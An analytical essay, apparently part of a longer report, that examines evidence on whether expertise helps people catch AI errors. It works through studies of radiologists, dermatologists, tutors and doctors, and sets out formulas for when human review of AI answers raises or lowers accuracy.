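No published experiment seems to have measured people's knowledge, randomly assigned them light or heavy checking, and counted the errors they caught. Villavicencio and colleagues logged checking but excluded medical workers. Li and colleagues compared levels of expertise but let people ask as much as they liked. Whether checking helps more when people know more therefore remains untested, and the case that it does rests on indirect evidence and the argument about choosing checks.

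A decisive experiment would first test people's knowledge of the subject, because job titles and years of experience are poor measures of it. The test should not reveal the errors they will later be asked to catch. Researchers would then group people by score and randomly assign half of each group to heavy checking. This would remove the link between effort and expertise that made the pooled example misleading. Random assignment alone would not show how much novices gain. With the invented rates, an experiment that ignored expertise would find that heavy checking raised the catch rate from 30% to 47.5%. That 17.5-point gain is correct as an average, but it is more than three times the novices' gain and little more than half the experts' gain.

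The light group could have two minutes and no sources, while the heavy group would have to spend 15 minutes and open at least three sources of their own choice. People told to check carefully may not do so, but logging links and searches would identify who complied. The researchers should still compare everyone by assigned group, because people who ignore the instructions may know more or less than the rest.

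Trattner describes tasks that make checking harder to avoid. A participant who is asked whether the evidence supports the sports-drink claim can copy the AI's verdict, but one who is asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict has to consider who took part in the trial. Trattner counts this as a check even if the participant gets the answer wrong. That is the right definition here, because counting only successful checks as effort would make experts look more hard-working than they are. But participants also get a hint from the question about where to look, so the task provides some method as well as requiring effort.

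Another option is to vary what people believe about the AI. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer that compared drafts with companies' financial filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The task needed only lookups, so the difference came entirely from how much the reviewer checked. With people, though, a stated error rate would probably also change how ready they were to reject an answer, which would make the effect of checking harder to isolate.

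A study should include correct answers as well as planted errors, because heavy checking might only make people reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer and two other interventions reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. The errors should also differ in what it takes to expose them. The product term for checking and knowledge might be positive for one kind of error, such as an invented source, and negative for another, such as a misreading of a real source, or the reverse. An average across both could be near zero and hide both effects.

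For each answer, the researchers would record whether the participant was suspicious, what they checked, whether the check revealed the error, and what final answer they gave. A scale of agreement is better than a yes-or-no question. Dong and colleagues used a scale in their study of teaching videos, which let them calculate that a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Like d′, this figure does not depend on how readily people reject answers in general.

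The experiment would have to be large. If the invented rates were true and each person judged one wrong answer, about 80 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the product term of 25 points. Detecting a product term of 5 points would take about 25 times as many people, or roughly 8,000 in all. Detecting the novices' own gain, from 10% to 15%, would take about 680 novices in each group. Having each person judge several answers would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because one person's judgments tend to be similar. A study with a few dozen novices could easily find no benefit from careful checking even if it helped them catch 50% more errors.

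## Which knowledge makes the difference

Studies of whether expertise helps people catch AI errors disagree partly because they measure expertise differently. Researchers use at least five measures, and each can be misleading. For example, a dermatologist with 20 years' practice may never have seen a particular rare lymphoma, while a student who read about it last week may recognise it in a photograph.

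| Measure | How researchers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or job title | They ask what people do, or check a register | It covers a whole profession, not the task at hand |
| Years of practice | They ask | People can practise for years without finding out when they were wrong |
| Self-rating | They ask people to rate their own knowledge | It partly measures confidence |
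| Accuracy without AI | They give people similar tasks without AI | Luck affects the score, and finding an answer differs from judging one |
| Knowledge of the exact point | They test it before showing the AI's answer | The test can give the error away |

### Titles and years

Makers of medical AI often test their products on groups of doctors, and *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* collects such results from Japan. In one test, three radiologists scored 0.713 without AI and 0.772 with it, while seven non-specialists scored 0.714 and 0.771. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the radiologists were no better at this task to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about whether expertise affects how people use AI.

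Years of practice mattered more than profession in another of these tests, in which 20 doctors looked for aneurysms. Without AI, less experienced doctors scored about 0.65 and more experienced doctors about 0.80, whether they were radiologists or neurosurgeons.

Years of experience can also be a misleading measure of skill. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, senior residents working without AI were about as accurate as junior residents (76.1% against 75.8%), while consultants reached 82.3%. Among the freelance developers who built a small website, years of programming explained little of the variation in security scores.

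Few studies give professionals and laypeople the same task, but *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and online crowdworkers make the same decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without explaining it, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%, a significant difference. On the same questions without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly. So the tutors may have been better at resisting the AI, not just better at the task. They may also have been more willing to reject its labels, whether right or wrong. When the AI gave only written reasoning with its label, the difference between the groups was not significant.

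### Which radiologists AI helps

Yu, Moehring and colleagues tested several measures on the same people in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). In their data, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologist and the AI each gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung. The benefit of AI was how many points closer it brought the radiologist's estimate to the true probability.

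Averaged over all findings, this benefit ranged from 1.4 points for the radiologist whom AI helped most to −1.3 for the one it harmed most. The researchers tried to predict it from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the two groups by about 0.83 points. These three facts were therefore poor predictors, although a rough calculation from the margins of error suggests the true difference could be as large as about 0.4 points in either direction.

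Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either. A careless analysis of the data seems to confirm the common expectation that weaker radiologists gain most, because of regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists would each get 70% of cases right in the long run, but on the cases they read without AI, one is lucky and scores 80% and the other is unlucky and scores 60%. If the AI is useless, both will probably score about 70% with it, so the unlucky radiologist will seem to have gained 10 points and the lucky one to have lost 10. Regression to the mean also explains part of Kruger and Dunning's famous result.

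Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly 0.3 points of benefit, and the relationship was highly significant. With separate cases, it was no longer significant. Earlier reports that AI helps weaker readers most may have the same problem, and many are based on very few people. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the studies had only one reader at some level of experience.

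Radiologists who were more accurate without AI also tended to be more accurate with it. A hospital that wants the most accurate final readings should therefore still prefer its best radiologists, even if AI helps them no more than it helps their colleagues.

### Equal benefit, unequal protection

How much AI helps people is a poor measure of how well they catch its errors, because it combines what they gain from right answers with what they lose from wrong ones. In this invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time.

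| | Change in accuracy when the AI is right | Change when the AI is wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | +10 points | −20 points | +4 points |
| Senior doctors | +6 points | −4 points | +4 points |

Experience doesn't predict the overall benefit here, but the AI's errors harm junior doctors five times as much as experienced ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a similar pattern in real studies. In one from Taiwan, the most junior readers improved most with AI. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most easily.

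The readings that Yu and colleagues averaged included few serious AI errors. The AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth for 176,130 readings and more than 80 points off for only 371. On those 371, radiologists were about 17 points further from the truth with AI than without it, so they did not catch all of its worst mistakes. But 371 readings are too few for an average over all cases to show whether experienced radiologists caught more of these mistakes.

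The mammogram experiment was better suited to that question because many of its suggestions were wrong, and experience clearly protected radiologists there. A later test also suggests that experience helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents read descriptions of breast cases along with AI risk estimates. More advanced training strongly protected them from automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents had shown the bias in half of the cases, senior residents would have shown it in about 8%. The true effect could be much smaller, since small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The residents also worked from text rather than images.

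### Why specialists can look alike

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also found almost no link between dermatologists' experience and how much their accuracy improved when an AI explained its diagnoses. In their study, 76 dermatologists classified 16 pictures as melanoma or an ordinary mole, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with its explanations too. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Among the 61 dermatologists in the analysis of experience, the correlation between experience and improvement was −0.08.

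This is weak evidence about who catches AI errors, because the outcome was how much explanations further helped people who already had the AI's diagnosis. The average improvement was less than half a picture per dermatologist, and some of it may have come from a second look, since everyone saw the same pictures again. The measure of experience is called self-reported expertise in one place in the paper and experience level in another. With 61 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.18.

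More experienced dermatologists fixed their eyes on fewer points on the screen, with a correlation of −0.44 when they had only the AI's diagnosis. They may need fewer looks, so a researcher who used eye movements to measure checking effort could wrongly conclude that experts check less.

Even a precise finding of no correlation among specialists would not contradict a large gap between specialists and laypeople. All dermatologists have learned the warning signs of melanoma, so they differ from one another much less than they differ from the public. A correlation shrinks when a study includes only part of the range. If r is the correlation across everyone, and u is the spread of knowledge among specialists divided by the spread across everyone, then under simple assumptions the correlation among specialists is

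r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

Suppose knowledge of skin disease correlates at 0.6 with sensitivity to AI errors across the whole population, and this knowledge varies only a quarter as much among dermatologists. The correlation among dermatologists would then be about 0.18, and a study of 61 of them would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting it.

Knowledge may also stop helping once a person has enough of it. Someone who knows that a cell copies its DNA before it divides can catch the mistake in the biology video, and ten more years of studying biology would help little. But a narrow range of expertise among participants can't explain every null result, since experience made a large difference among the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

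### Self-ratings and skill with AI

Self-ratings are easy to collect and suit some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses them because it is about people's sense of their own competence. Self-ratings are much less suitable for finding out whether knowledge helps.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) sorted 85 people into four groups by how they rated their knowledge of home energy use and their AI literacy (their understanding of AI and skill at using it). Participants used GPT-4o to find five ways to cut a household's energy use. The groups differed significantly on only one of 20 measures, the share of the right appliances they identified (p = 0.037). Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. The paper attributes the difference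 to AI literacy, but one passage says people with low AI literacy did better and another says people with high AI literacy did. Participants also had no direct access to the energy data during the conversation, so even a real expert could not have checked GPT-4o's calculations.

If skill with AI were enough to catch its errors, organisations could train everyone in that one skill instead of finding an expert for every subject. The best-known evidence against that idea is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In its first study, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT alongside. They got 13.0 right on average, slightly fewer than ChatGPT alone (13.7), but thought they had got 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate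 their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21, and 0.20 in a second study of 245 AI users.

These correlations are small, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Both measures are also self-ratings, so the correlations could arise because some people tend to rate themselves generously. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no relationship with the number of problems people solved. The other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, were more weakly linked to overestimation, and only one of those links was significant, in one study. The results are therefore better evidence that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't help than that being knowledgeable does harm.

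Aalto University's article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* overstates the evidence. In the second study, people who solved the problems without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for those who used it. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in the article that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. That is plausible, because a user can know how a language model is built without knowing which of its answers about contract law are wrong.

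Practical training may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model on a science task, but their ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed. Those ratings did not predict how students behaved or how well they did. A study that measures AI skill only by questionnaire could therefore miss a benefit.

One useful kind of knowledge about AI is how often a particular system is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions with a chatbot that had argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the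 reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. So people can learn which chatbot to trust without knowing the subject, but someone has to tell them the right answers. Even then, they learn how reliable the chatbot is overall, not whether a particular answer is right.

### Confidence in a neighbouring field

Expertise might even do harm just outside its own field. Mars argued this in January 2026 and called the problem "transitive expert error". A neighbouring field may share the vocabulary and patterns of the expert's own but have different underlying causes. The expert then makes a quick, confident judgment that feels just like a sound one, so nothing prompts them to check it. Careful thought may not help, because the expert still reasons from the causes that apply in their own field. A novice who feels unsure is more likely to be cautious.

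For example, a doctor who treats adults might check the drug dose an AI suggests for a newborn by scaling down the adult dose for body weight. The dose could be dangerous even if the arithmetic is correct, because newborns clear many drugs differently from adults. A parent who doesn't know how to work out the dose might ask a pharmacist.

Mars argues for this without presenting new data and says that an experiment is still to come, but asserts in the abstract that experts in this position "reliably underperform novices". The evidence Mars cites includes Philip Tetlock's 20-year study, in which political experts forecast little better than chance, and research in which surgeons recommended operations far more readily than other doctors would. Neither compares experts in a neighbouring field with novices on the same problems, a comparison the claim requires.

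It is easier to believe the weaker claim that knowledge doesn't carry over well to neighbouring fields. In the *DeepFact* pilot, specialists seemed slower and less accurate when they checked reports on a neighbouring branch of their subject, but they may still have done better than laypeople would have. To test the stronger claim that knowledge of a neighbouring field gives no advantage over laypeople, researchers could give AI answers about doses for newborns to laypeople and to doctors who treat adults, let both groups look things up, and compare their sensitivity.

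### Knowing the exact point

The differences are clearest when researchers measure whether people know the answer to the specific question. When CORA, the AI that cites medical texts, was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer about two thirds of the time, while those who had first answered incorrectly never ended with the right one. Because they were all physicians, grouping them by job title would not have shown this difference.

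Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because a physician who starts with the right answer only has to keep it, while one who starts with a wrong answer has to find the right one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about correct overrides than about error detection. Some of the right first answers were probably lucky guesses.

Jones and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing detection. People answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer before discussing some of them with an adviser. True arguments persuaded them more than false ones only when they had been very confident beforehand. This fits the idea that people need some grasp of the specific point to judge an argument about it. But confidence was a rough measure of knowledge, since the researchers had chosen questions that people often get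 wrong. In an earlier trial of the questions, students were 64% confident on average but answered 47% of them correctly.

Even people who know the relevant fact don't always catch an AI's error. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people received AI advice that was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, those with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up right answers they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought the AI's advice less and answered more accurately.

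People who don't know the relevant fact can sometimes find it out. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work suggesting that people's ability to verify a claim independently predicts their reliance on an AI better than whether the AI gives an explanation. A junior developer noticed that AI-written code was missing an identity check because they knew to expect one, but a more senior colleague with a good checklist could have found the omission too.

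On present evidence, knowing the exact point or being able to verify it best predicts whether someone will catch an AI error. The best general substitute is probably a person's accuracy on similar questions without AI, because it estimates how often they will know the next point. This accuracy is less certain to predict sensitivity. It did not do so systematically in Berger and colleagues' data, and its link with deference among the laypeople who sorted moles came partly from the researchers' labelling. Years spent on the same narrow task come next, mainly because of the mammogram experiment. Job titles are cruder, and self-ratings have the least support. This ranking is tentative because no study has compared all five measures on the same people and the same AI errors.

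An organisation can test its checkers on a sample of the points they might meet. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to a particular AI, on cases like those in the clinic, before deciding who should use it. If the sample included enough wrong AI answers as well as right ones, the hospital could calculate each radiologist's sensitivity directly instead of guessing it from a CV.

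## When experts reject correct answers

A hospital can't decide whether its radiologists should overrule an AI from their sensitivity alone, because the decision also depends on how often the AI is right. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, a reviewer can correct at most 50 errors but could wrongly override any of the 950 correct answers. Even a reviewer who is good at catching errors and rarely overrides correct answers can therefore introduce more errors than they fix.

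### When review pays

Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, f the share of right answers the reviewer rejects, and c the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects. In signal detection terms, c is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Rejecting a wrong answer improves accuracy only if the reviewer then supplies the right one, which happens with probability r.

After the review, the right answers consist of those the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), and the errors the reviewer corrected, (1 − a)cr. Final accuracy is therefore

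a(1 − f) + (1 − a)cr.

The AI alone would score a, so review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)cr > af.

In other words, the odds that an AI answer is right, a/(1 − a), must be lower than cr/f. (The formula assumes that every false override ends in a wrong answer.)

An expert who rejects 60% of wrong answers, corrects 80% of the ones she rejects, and rejects only 5% of right answers has a cr/f of 9.6. So she improves on any AI that is right less than about 90.6% of the time.

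| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 40 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 48 | 45 | 90.3% |
| 95% | 24 | 47.5 | 92.65% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 49.5 | 94.5% |

With the same skill, she adds 0.3 points to the 90% system and subtracts 2.35 points from the 95% system.

She could avoid the loss by rejecting fewer answers as the AI improves. In the basic version of signal detection theory, her rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. With the same sensitivity and the 95% system, she would do best by rejecting about 0.4% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones, for a final accuracy of about 95.5%. That raises accuracy by only about half a percentage point and misses about three quarters of the AI's errors. It also assumes that she knows how good the AI is and adjusts to it perfectly, and real experts may not adjust nearly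 so well.

### Tutors and crowdworkers

The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* supplies most of the numbers the formula needs. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it mentioned the student's effort and not just ability. GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was right 80% of the time. With only two possible labels, r is 1. These are the results when people saw the label without an explanation:

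| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels rejected (f) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong labels rejected (c) | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Final accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors, but they also overrode more of its correct labels. Their sensitivity, calculated from the average rates, was almost the same as the crowdworkers'. So the tutors seem to have been more willing to reject labels, not better at telling which ones were wrong. This lowered their accuracy because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. At these rates, tutors would have outscored crowdworkers only if the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time. Neither group came close to the 80% they would have scored by accepting every label.

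Raees and Papangelis point out that people who do well by following an accurate AI are merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. That seems a fair description of the crowdworkers. But a tutoring company that only wanted correct labels would have done better with the compliant crowdworkers than with the sceptical tutors.

The experiment is weaker evidence about experts than its abstract suggests. Crowdworkers gained 2.8 points from the AI's label and tutors gained 0.7, but the benefit of AI help in general did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.34). Without AI, the tutors did no better than the crowdworkers. The tutors' average age was 22, and both groups had just completed a short course on effective praise. The tutors had professional training but were hardly experts at this task. Some of their false overrides may even have been defensible, since the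 correct labels came from two experienced tutors who sometimes disagreed, with a learning scientist settling their disagreements.

### Experts who discount advice

Better-qualified people have also ignored useful advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, which compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and told others that the same advice came from people. Laypeople gave the advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, among participants who received algorithmic advice, laypeople made more accurate forecasts than professionals.

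The finding about accuracy rests on only three forecasts. One was about Tesla's car deliveries, which is not a national security question. In another, the advice was that there was a 12% chance a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. One did so days before the deadline, so the professionals were not wrong to discount that advice. They also discounted advice from people, so they may have been confident in their own judgment rather than suspicious of algorithms.

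Senior doctors made better use of AI than their juniors in a study of rare bone diseases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, asked 42 orthopaedic doctors to diagnose 40 cases, then showed them the suggestions of a language model that was right on 36. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior doctors and from 42.2% to 68.8% among intermediate-level doctors. The gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), but the senior doctors' final accuracy was much closer to the AI's 90%.

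Both groups would still have done better by copying the AI. The formula shows that senior doctors must have ended with a wrong diagnosis in at least 7% of the cases the AI got right, and intermediate doctors in at least 24%. The doctors may have been cautious partly because the instructions warned that the AI's suggestions might be wrong.

Doctors can also gain little from an AI that outperforms them when they have to write the prompts themselves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The gap between the model alone and the doctors with access to it doesn't necessarily mean they rejected correct answers, because some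 may never have gotten the right answer from the model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 radiologists used AI advice. Their experiment supplied the chest X-ray data that Yu and colleagues analysed. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average view of five chest specialists.

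The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. This improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own:

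log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own judgment (not the d′ of signal detection theory). An ideal reasoner would set both to 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

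An invented case shows how the second mistake does harm. A condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that makes her 30% sure a patient has it. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow, so its estimate adds no new information. But because 30% is well above 10%, she treats the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, her probability rises to about 40%.

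Underweighting the AI could not have caused this harm on its own. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is to underweight the AI, while weighing her own evidence correctly, makes decisions at least as good as she would without it, because she adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the underweighting, and could make the double counting worse.

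*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion. If people ignore how much of the AI's information they already have, a weak AI makes their judgments worse whenever that overlap is more than half. The AI has to be more capable to help as the overlap grows.

These radiologists gave probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting the AI's answers, so the experiment provides no false-override rate for the formula. The AI was also an image classifier, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their advice on dividing work between people and AI may not hold for generative AI, which can explain its output and answer questions.

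### When some errors cost more

Defenders of expert review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A pharmacist who questions 50 correct prescriptions and prevents one fatal overdose lowers the accuracy of the process, but few patients would want her to stop checking prescriptions.

Costs are easy to add to the formula. If leaving an AI error in place costs M, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one costs F, review is worthwhile when

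(1 − a)cr × M > af × F.

For the expert in the example, reviewing the 95% system is worthwhile if an AI error does at least twice as much harm as one of her own. At 99% accuracy, an AI error has to do about 10 times as much harm, and at 99.9% about 100 times as much. Where an AI error could kill someone and a false override only wastes money, the ratio may be far higher than 100, and review would be worthwhile even with a very accurate AI.

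The case for review is even stronger if the reviewer can stop an answer without replacing it. The pharmacist can phone the doctor without knowing the right dose, so r no longer matters. A false alarm then causes only a delay. If D is the harm from that delay, the condition becomes (1 − a)c × M > af × D. This condition applies only where someone else can settle the question.

But high stakes don't always strengthen the case for a reviewer. A radiologist may overrule a correct finding of cancer, and then the override is the harmful mistake. Also, c must be the rate at which the reviewer catches serious errors, which may be lower than the rate for errors in general. When laypeople sorted moles with an AI's help, nearly all their improvement came from classifying harmless moles, not melanomas.

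Agarwal and colleagues estimated how costs should affect who reads an X-ray for clouded areas in the lungs. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rose, radiologists should take over more cases, up to about half, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers calculated these shares from their experiment and did not test the arrangement in a hospital.

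### As AI overtakes the experts

A reviewer who replaces the AI's answer with her own whenever the two differ will be exactly as accurate as she is alone. If the AI is more accurate than she is, her changes will make the final answers less accurate overall. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she has to know when her judgment is better than the AI's.

The clearest test of what happens with a better AI used laypeople. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. They randomly assigned each person an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and told them which. People were right about 57% of the time with the weaker AI and 76% with the stronger one. They therefore did about as well as the weaker AI would have done alone, but about 13 points worse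 than the stronger one.

People followed the better AI more often than the weaker one, but they still rejected too many of its predictions. Rejecting one in six of them at random would have lowered accuracy by the same 13 points, compared with only about one point for the weaker AI. People were especially reluctant to accept confident predictions that someone was lying, perhaps because they disliked accusing anyone. Experts in other fields may have better reasons for rejecting predictions, so the loss may not be the same size for them.

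A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Humanwashing* (2026), found a similar pattern. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than people and raised it where it was not. Because these losses are relative to the better of the two alone, they do not imply that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, as *Humanwashing* infers. In the worked example, the expert goes from helping to harming as the AI improves from 90% to 95%, yet final accuracy still rises from 90.3% to 92.65%.

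Human reviewers can also improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers who used the AI generally did better than either alone. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and accepted most of its correct recommendations.

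The remaining errors may become harder to see as AI improves, but this is mostly inference. Developers can most easily fix the mistakes that users notice and report, which would leave the subtle ones, and experts already miss many planted errors. If the expert in the example caught only 30% of the 95% system's errors, instead of 60%, an AI error would have to do four times as much harm as a false override for review to be worthwhile. But a better AI might also make strange mistakes that any expert would spot. To test this, the same experts would have to review the natural errors of successive models, and no published study seems to have tried it.

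*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 122 questions on which an AI was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. This suggests that people struggle to correct an AI in the cases where it most needs correcting. It does not show that better models make errors that are harder to spot, because the questions may have been hard for everyone.

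An expert can still improve a better AI by reviewing only some of its answers. Suppose the 95% system marks 100 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain, and 80 of those are right. If the expert reviews only these, with the same skill as before, she corrects about 10 errors and spoils 4 right answers. Accuracy rises to about 95.6%, compared with 92.65% if she reviews everything. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists outperformed the AI when it was unsure, and did so best without seeing its prediction, which supports this approach. Selective review would still miss the 30 errors among the 900 unmarked answers.
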